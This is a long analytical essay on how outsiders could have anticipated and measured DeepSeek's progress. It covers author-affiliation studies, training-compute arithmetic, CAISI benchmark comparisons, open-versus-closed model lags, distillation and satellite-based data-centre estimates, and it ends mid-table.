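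Some of the shock came from people misunderstanding the models after their release. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told a House subcommittee that they were about as good as the best American models of the previous summer. He argued in *DeepSeek* that press coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement. People who used free chatbots had never seen a model write out its reasoning. American companies already knew some of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques but had kept them private, so the public thought they were new. Better warning would have prevented that part of the reaction only if someone had also explained the models to investors.

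### Collection, attention or judgement

The papers and models were free to download and the interviews were online, so collection was not the main problem. Outsiders lacked reliable figures for DeepSeek's chips and total spending, but they did not need those figures to judge how well the models worked.

It is harder to tell whether the intelligence agencies were paying attention, because most of their work is secret. Some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. An analyst may have written a warning that senior officials ignored or never saw. But officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, so any such warning had little effect.

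Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the same House hearing that DeepSeek's research was public and its dependence on American chips was known, yet the government's first reaction relied entirely on what the company said about its own models (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). "The real issue is a lack of institutional technical capability", he said. He proposed a permanent team to predict what unreleased foreign models could do, interpret the specifications of foreign chips, and combine intelligence reports with information from American developers. The team would also forecast the consequences for cyber and biological security, and advise on matters such as the technical limits in export controls. Fist suggested placing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology because the institute can hire flexibly and pays relatively well.

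Fist wanted to recruit people who had worked on the largest models, nearly all of whom were outside government. In support, he noted that the median age of federal scientists and engineers was over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. His source for the second figure was a social media post, and age is a poor measure of experience, which is the more convincing reason to recruit them. In June 2024 a small team with suitable computers could have tested Coder-V2 and GPT-4 Turbo on the same new programming problems and told officials within weeks whether DeepSeek's claim was true.

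Measuring how far a foreign model lags behind an American one requires knowledge of both. A commentary on Fox News argued that because spy agencies have always focused on other countries, they never developed a strong ability to compare American and foreign technology. The Cipher Brief's contributor wrote that analysts also had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American companies, because their agencies treated such contact as intelligence collection.

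But OpenAI's many technical experts were surprised too. A government team recruited from American laboratories might have shared their assumption that the nearest competitor was American. A writer for the Sinica Podcast attributed the shock partly to "hubristic confidence" that America would lead technological innovation. That explanation fits Mulligan's account better than a shortage of expertise does. Fist's team would have helped most if someone had required it to test the leading Chinese models on a schedule, whether or not its members expected the models to be good.

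### Could anyone have picked out DeepSeek?

The Cipher Brief's contributor argued that the signs had been there for anyone who knew where to look, citing the Chinese press profiles of 2023, the company's stated ambition, its 1,950-square-metre office in a Beijing technology district, and SemiAnalysis's coverage. Analysts could also have started from government policy, since Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered developers up to 250 million yuan a year towards computing costs. The contributor acknowledged the benefit of hindsight and raised the objection that a single company is hard to pick out in China's technology industry.

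The objection holds for several of these signs. Any well-funded start-up rents an office, so a large office is weak evidence that a company will build an excellent model. Hangzhou's subsidy could have led an analyst to the city but not to DeepSeek in particular, because Alibaba and many smaller companies are there too. Grand ambitions were also common in 2023, when Yu described High-Flyer as one of a "swarming multitude" of competitors.

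The chips were a much better sign, since few companies had 10,000 of them. Yu's 2024 article also listed seven Chinese start-ups building large models, including DeepSeek. Together the two lists contain at most eleven organisations, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek count as one. Journalists drew up both lists before anyone knew which company would succeed, so hindsight did not affect the selection. A few analysts could have tested every model these organisations released without guessing which was most promising.

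By the summer of 2024, the government could reasonably have expected a warning that one of about eleven Chinese organisations might soon be only months behind the best American models, but not a forecast of R1's release date or the fall in Nvidia's shares. ASPI's claim that its research rankings made DeepSeek's advance foreseeable was weaker still, because the rankings did not single out any company.

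Hindsight still makes it hard to judge the specialists fairly. ChinaTalk impressively singled out DeepSeek two months before the crash. But as with the Open Source Center's reports on North Korea, a fair assessment would also have to count the newsletters' wrong picks.

### Reading job advertisements

Job advertisements can give earlier notice than papers, because a company has to recruit people before they can publish. DeepSeek began hiring about a year before its first paper. Analysts look in the advertisements for mentions of skills, hardware and scale. If a company wants an engineer to keep a training run going across 10,000 chips of a named type, it probably has such a cluster or expects to get one. A sudden increase in vacancies for people who prepare training data may mean a new model is coming.

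A job advertisement describes what an employer hopes for, and the employer may never fill the post or receive the chips. Start-ups also have a reason to exaggerate their size, since good engineers want to work with large computers. The same vacancy may appear on several websites or stay up for months after someone has taken the job. Analysts therefore need to remove duplicates and check how often similar past advertisements led to an actual cluster or model.

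DeepSeek would have been difficult to track through job postings. High-Flyer already employed AI specialists, so a few more vacancies would not have looked unusual, and it did not need to advertise for staff it lent to DeepSeek. Liang told Yu in 2023 that he wanted passion and a solid grasp of the basics, and that little else mattered. He filled core technical posts mainly with people who had graduated within the previous two years. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek generally did not define roles in advance. Job titles and lists of required experience are poor guides to the work of a company that hires this way.

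### The Hoover study of DeepSeek's authors

After the models came out, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University studied the people behind them in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a paper for the university's Hoover Institution. They collected all 223 author names from the company's five papers and searched for them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records people's publications, citations and institutions. They found 211, of whom 201 had at least one institution listed. They then used software to arrange each person's institutions by year and trace moves between countries.

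Of the 201 researchers, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. In 2025, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China could now produce first-rate AI researchers without foreign training, and that American universities were educating people who then took their skills home.

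In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, they added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4:

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart wrote that most of their findings had sharpened. The share of researchers with purely Chinese careers fell slightly, while the share with American experience rose. Neither change means much, because they had also tightened the rules for including authors, and affiliations were missing for 85 of the 356. The share with purely Chinese careers would be 65 per cent if all 85 had worked only in China, and 41 per cent if none had. Johnston and Zegart acknowledge that citations rose partly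 because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers. They also found that people who had stayed longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there, but only 13 had stayed for five years or more.

### Mistaken identities

The study's biggest weakness is how it matches names to careers. Many Chinese people share a name, particularly when written in the Latin alphabet without tones or characters, so a catalogue can easily merge two people's publications. Zegart and Johnston published no error rate for their matches, and several of their results look wrong.

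The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a cancer hospital in Texas and an early-childhood charity. A few AI researchers work in medicine, but the list also includes Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. Both names often appear in the small print of scientific papers, so OpenAlex's software may have mistaken them for employers. Some authors are listed at an American children's hospital and a drug company in 2025, although they had just helped to build a Chinese language model. Some may have changed jobs, but other listings probably refer to different people with the same names.

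Liang's own case is the clearest reason to treat these records with caution. Zegart and Johnston describe him as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Yu, who had interviewed him twice, wrote that he had a purely local background, unlike many other hedge fund founders. He is unlikely to have hidden an American career from a journalist who was profiling him. He did have a reason to exaggerate how home-grown his team was. He told Yu that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, yet in the Hoover data, eight of the 31 people who worked on all five papers, including V2's, had American affiliations.

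False matches would strengthen one of the study's conclusions and weaken others. If some of the American careers belong to other people, DeepSeek's staff are even more home-grown than the study suggests, and its count of those who trained in the United States and returned to China is too high. A single misattributed publication could produce a false one-year stay in the United States, the most common length in the data. Merged profiles also inflate citation counts, which weakens the finding that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports had claimed.

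OpenAlex can also understate researchers' time abroad. It takes affiliations from publications, so someone who earned a master's degree in California without publishing would appear never to have left China. A person who changes jobs may also keep the old affiliation until their next paper. Zegart and Johnston could estimate the size of both errors by checking a random sample of 50 authors by hand against CVs and university websites.

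### From names to capability

A simple count of the names on DeepSeek's papers would have exaggerated the company's growth. The first paper left out 53 contributors who labelled data or worked on business and compliance, and 40 of them became authors later. V3's 197 authors included 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. It is better to count only the people listed under research and engineering, who increased from 105 in the V2 paper to 148 in the V3 paper seven months later. That increase was useful evidence, available before the crash, that the technical team was expanding quickly.

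Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people OpenAI credited on o1. They suggested that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published than OpenAI's researchers, but this compares a select group at DeepSeek with everyone on OpenAI's list. Across the full lists, the median author had 249 citations at DeepSeek and 338 at OpenAI. A comparison with other Chinese start-ups would have been more useful. If their researchers had similar backgrounds, education cannot explain why DeepSeek did better, and an analyst with all the author lists in 2024 could not have used them to predict which company would do best.

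Staff records are even less useful for measuring how good a model is. Thirty-one people helped write both the January 2024 paper, which compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-3.5, and the January 2025 paper, which compared R1 with o1. Their names and education had not changed in that year, but their models had improved enormously, and outsiders could find out by how much only by testing them.

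## Testing released models and reading their technical reports, 2025–2026

DeepSeek's technical reports describe how the company trained its models. Because the weights are also public, anyone with suitable computers can count the parameters and rerun the benchmarks. Outsiders can't measure the number of training tokens or chip hours, so they have to rely on DeepSeek for those figures, though they can check whether the figures are consistent with each other.

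### Calculating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, over and over. Each prediction takes about two operations for every parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A model's *active* parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. DeepSeek's recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An analyst who used the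 total parameter count would get a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported that this stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 1,000 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used a mixture. Its chips would therefore have run at between 17 and 35 per cent of their top speed, which is believable for a large training run.

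If the calculated speed had exceeded the chip's top speed, at least one of DeepSeek's figures would have been wrong. A plausible speed proves much less, because DeepSeek could have halved both the tokens and the chip-hours it reported without changing the result.

### What the $5.6 million left out

Two shorter stages brought V3's total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. It wrote that this covered only V3's official training, but during the panic of January 2025 many people took it for the cost of developing a frontier model. The figure excludes salaries, as well as earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It is an estimate of what someone who already had the finished method would pay to repeat the training run.

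The sum probably also leaves out the cost of making the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. That teaching was part of post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, worth about $10,000 at the assumed rent, which seems far too little to have covered making the R1 model as well.

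### V4 Pro and a smaller successor

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. The summary gives "more than 32T" training tokens for both Pro and a smaller model, Flash, and the detailed text gives 33 trillion for Pro. Using the larger figure, the formula yields 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's total.

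In September DeepSeek followed with a model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The formula is harder to apply to this model, which activates 8 billion parameters when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. A model has to predict every token during training, so 16 billion is probably the right number. Using 8 billion would halve the result.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate pre-training compute |
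|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek reports that, before post-training, V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro are about equally good at world knowledge, reasoning and coding. If so, the company reached the same level about five months later with less than half the compute. An analyst who ranked the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order, or at least greatly overstated the gap between them.

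The formula also leaves out post-training. This hardly matters for V3, where post-training took 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, rewarded them for good answers, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations excludes this work. The introduction to the V4 report also lacks a table of chip-hours like V3's, and outsiders dispute which chips DeepSeek used.

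### The US government's test of V4 Pro

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Fist had wanted to put his team of technical experts.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the results showed that "American AI dominates". Lutnick oversees CAISI, so readers might reasonably question, given his comment, whether the agency can produce a fair test.

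There are some reasons to trust CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Some of its findings favoured DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's.

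The nine benchmarks cover five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
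| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Overall score** | | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the odds that the model solves the task are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The method can put models on one scale even if they have not all attempted the same tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap.

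On CAISI's scale, each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, wrongly reported that 200 points make a model three times more likely to solve a task, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 150 per cent.

GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3 to the power 2.3, or about 12.5. If V4 Pro has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, or odds of 0.25, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 3.1, or a 76 per cent chance. This calculation applies to a single task and won't reproduce the percentages in the table, because every benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, including some both models solve and some neither does.

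To convert points into months, CAISI looked for when American models had been as good as V4 Pro. The nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so V4 Pro's capability lag was about eight months. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. If American models climbed steadily from about 800 to 1260 points in those eight months, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress.

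The choice of benchmarks matters much more than that margin. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine, and at least 33 points behind on the other three: hacking puzzles, PortBench (which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language) and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weights the five domains equally, so those three benchmarks make up half the total weight, while each mathematics competition makes up a fifteenth. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. An evaluator who cared mainly about mathematics could have reported from the same results that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

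There is still a good argument for CAISI's weighting. When every model scores above 90 per cent on a benchmark, it is hard to tell which is best, so three close results in mathematics may reflect the limits of the exams more than the abilities of the models.

### Eight months, or three to six

DeepSeek estimated its own lag in reasoning at about three to six months, and thought V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's estimate of its lag was more modest than the results in its benchmark table. CAISI calculated that the table alone would put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old.

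Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did badly on three, and two of those, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use private tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. The first range is close to CAISI's figure and the second is close to DeepSeek's.

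Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train it on similar questions. Either would make the model look better on public tests than on new work. But private benchmarks may also test different skills, such as completing long software projects. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by writing new questions in the style of a public benchmark, keeping them secret, and checking whether V4 Pro's score fell further than GPT-5.5's.

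Other evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with its estimate of three months for an earlier period. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than half a year apart, but the average lag is shorter, probably because the frontier rises in steps. An open model slightly worse than GPT-5 has its lag measured from GPT-5's release, while a slightly better one has its lag measured from the release of the next leading model, which may have come months later.

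A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag was 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. If it had doubled every 3.9 months, the lag would have been 3.1 months, even with the same ratio between closed and open models' task lengths.

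For a longer view, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, took the day each model's weights became public and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score:

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag at release |
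|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

The figure for R1 is close to the five months that OpenAI's Mulligan remembered. The figures show no clear trend between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that open-weight models have improved at roughly the same pace as closed ones. In *Prediction*, Dborin, who works for a company that runs open models for customers, used another Artificial Analysis index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

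That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag at release therefore always understates the average lag over time. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so China led the United States by about three months in open-weight models while trailing the American closed models.

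CAISI's estimate of eight months seems the better guide to how V4 Pro would do on unfamiliar work, and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months to how it does on problems with checkable answers. Neither estimate helps much in assessing a particular danger such as hacking, for which CAISI's scores of 32 and 71 per cent are more useful.

DeepSeek's later claims are harder to use. It wrote that V4.1 Flash could complete "over 95% of real-world tasks", which nobody can check without a list of the tasks. In the same report, it acknowledged that the model trailed larger ones in expert scientific work and in handling images.

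### Why a release is only a lower bound

All these lags are between models that companies have released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and in late 2026 two American companies showed that they had better models they hadn't released. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts ended with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

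Chinese companies have unreleased models too. In December 2024, about a month before releasing R1, DeepSeek disclosed in its V3 technical report that it was already using an R1 model as a teacher.

The lag between the two countries' best internal models equals the lag between their released models, plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies hold theirs back. In an invented example, if the released lag is three months, American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the internal lag is six months. If the holding times are reversed, it is zero. Outsiders have no good estimate of the holding time for China. A released model's score is a lower bound on what its maker can do, but the gap between two lower bounds could be larger or smaller than the real gap.

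Some Chinese flagship models are not open-weight. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Outsiders can pay to use such a model and score its answers, but they can't count its parameters or retrain it. A study of the best open-weight models would not include Qwen4-Max.

Companies can also weaken a model on purpose. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, though its predecessor scored only 33. Moonshot can evidently build a better hacking model than the one it released. Because CAISI gives cyber a fifth of the total weight, such a change would also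 increase a model's measured lag in general ability. Moonshot disclosed the change, but another company might not.

Testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. CAISI limited how much text each model could read and write per task, and its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The eight-month lag applies only to the version CAISI tested, the April preview of V4 Pro. By August DeepSeek had released a newer version, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists with 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion.

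Benchmarks may miss some advantages of closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A company that only publishes weights gets much less of that feedback because others run its models.

### Training on a rival's answers

A high score is a lower bound on a company's ability only if the company did the work itself. Developers can take a shortcut called distillation, in which they send a strong "teacher" model thousands of problems, save its answers and reasoning, and train a "student" model to produce the same text. They don't need the teacher's weights, so they can use a rival's model if they can send it questions. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models.

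V3 shows that a teacher model can improve another model substantially while adding little to its reported compute. DeepSeek wrote that learning from R1 "notably improves" V3's reasoning, yet post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. R1 was DeepSeek's own model, so the skill was DeepSeek's too. If the teacher had been an American model, the benchmark scores and the result of the compute formula would have looked the same. Readers would have credited DeepSeek with remarkable efficiency when another company had paid for part of the result.

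Whether a company trains on answers from its rivals' models matters most for forecasts. A company can't train on answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, so one that depends on rivals' models should usually trail them by a few months. But an independent company with fewer chips might trail by a few months too. A steady lag is therefore about equally likely for either kind of company (a likelihood ratio close to 1) and does little to tell them apart. If American companies blocked access to their models' answers, only the dependent company would slow down.

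Analysts have some ways to tell whether a model's abilities were copied from another model or developed independently. A model that beats every model it could have copied on new private tasks must have learned something elsewhere. Shared mistakes, especially odd ones, are evidence of copying. Some models give another company's name when asked who made them, but this is weak evidence because they may have picked up the name from the many chatbot transcripts online. DeepSeek reported that it filtered mass-produced machine text out of V4's web data to protect the model's quality. The filter may have missed some answers from American chatbots, and it did not apply to the material DeepSeek generated itself.

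Much of the material developers now use in post-training is synthetic. DeepSeek attributed all the substantive changes in V4.1 Flash's post-training to its data, including large automated systems that create practice tasks. An outsider can't tell from the weights which models helped write those tasks. An independent auditor with access to the training data could find out, but a technical report can't replace such an audit.

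### Anthropic's correction

The number of parameters in an open-weight model is known, but outsiders have to estimate it for closed models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes several methods. Larger models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts, so their scores on such questions give a rough idea of size. Questions about dates help show when a model was trained. Shankar warns that these estimates are hard to check because companies keep most of the relevant information secret.

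On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released some information about its training compute. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Several took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the figure includes post-training, which makes the overestimates look worse.

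Vladimir Nesov revised his own published estimates in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in their initial training, at least three times the limit. He now thinks they may have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. His new explanation is that Anthropic's chips used slower 16-bit arithmetic, ran further below their top speed, and processed fewer tokens per parameter than he had assumed. None of his three earlier assumptions was wildly wrong, but all of them had pushed the estimate in the same direction.

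Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison (2025) quoted a writer who said the company had told them that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Both corrections were downward, but they come from one company and don't justify dividing every outside estimate by three. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders may have overestimated its compute by more than anyone else's. As Nesov pointed out, "most" also leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10²⁶. Anthropic also had a political reason to speak, because it wanted to show that rules based on compute alone can miss capable models. Since June it had recommended lowering one proposed threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. That motive doesn't make the statement false, and McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect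 Anthropic more than most developers.

V4 Pro's pre-training, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall just under the lower threshold, so such a rule might cover the model only if post-training counted. The correction also shrinks the estimated compute gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek. On Nesov's old estimate, an Opus 4 model took about 30 times as much compute as V4 Pro's pre-training. For a Claude model below 10²⁶ operations, the ratio is at most about ten. The old figure would therefore make DeepSeek look at least three times as efficient, relative to Anthropic, as it was.

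## Estimating chips and data centres, 2025–2026

A company that leaves its chips out of a technical report must still house, power and cool them. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used the physical traces this leaves to estimate the computing power of individual data centres. It began with 13 large American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### From cooling towers to chips

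Epoch finds data centre sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images of freshly cleared land. A large building could be a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch's researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

Cooling is the most useful clue to a site's power, as an Epoch researcher explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and modern AI buildings produce so much that the equipment for removing it has to sit outside. Epoch's researchers count the units and their fans, measure them, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers themselves:

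**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The next step is to convert power into chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ power used per chip, including its share of the server and network**

The power used per chip depends on the chip model, which satellite images don't show. If nobody has disclosed the model, Epoch AI assumes that the building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents, using their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

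Analysts can check the images against documents. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints. Grid operators and utilities sometimes publish how much power a site has requested. For one large site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

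Documents of this kind are harder to find for most Chinese sites, and plans don't prove that the chips arrived. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes one planned centre with about 80,500 chips. The regional government of Xinjiang says it has already built a centre, but its computing power equals that of only about 12,000 H100s.

### How large the errors are

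A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. But Epoch's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

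These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted it after seeing some of the reference figures. A fairer test would use only sites whose true power became known after Epoch had published an estimate.

Some mistakes are much larger than a factor of 1.4. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

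The data centres that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A year later it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and it estimated that the sites it tracked held 46 per cent of the world total on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Few of those sites are in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch's data, counted three out of 86 in September and attributed the low number to what open sources can verify. Epoch listed at least four by November. Adding up the Chinese sites in Epoch's data would therefore badly underestimate China's computing power.

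*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is narrower in scope but explains more about how to interpret satellite images. Its two case studies are in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. It has no case study in China, though it includes a sample image of an Alibaba site. Its author had worked on Epoch's project, so it isn't an independent check of Epoch's methods.

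Images are best for checking claims about construction progress, as the Emirati case shows. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

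The study used images to estimate power at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published that one new substation there would supply 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about the same size, so the author used that figure to infer another 150, which the utility's later statements confirmed. Epoch's cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the same site, compared with a published figure of 300.

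FAS concludes that images work well for following construction at a known address but poorly for finding unknown data centres. This seriously limits their use in China, where many substations are inside ordinary-looking buildings and a secretive owner might not announce a data centre's address.

### The Omaha calculation

Even if analysts know a data centre's electrical power exactly, its computing power remains highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold 84,000 or 229,000 H100-equivalents, depending on its chips.

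Those are averages across old and new buildings. Epoch credits every building in Omaha with 79 megawatts, so subtracting each total from the next shows how much the chips matter:

| Building | Opening | H100-equivalents added | Per megawatt |
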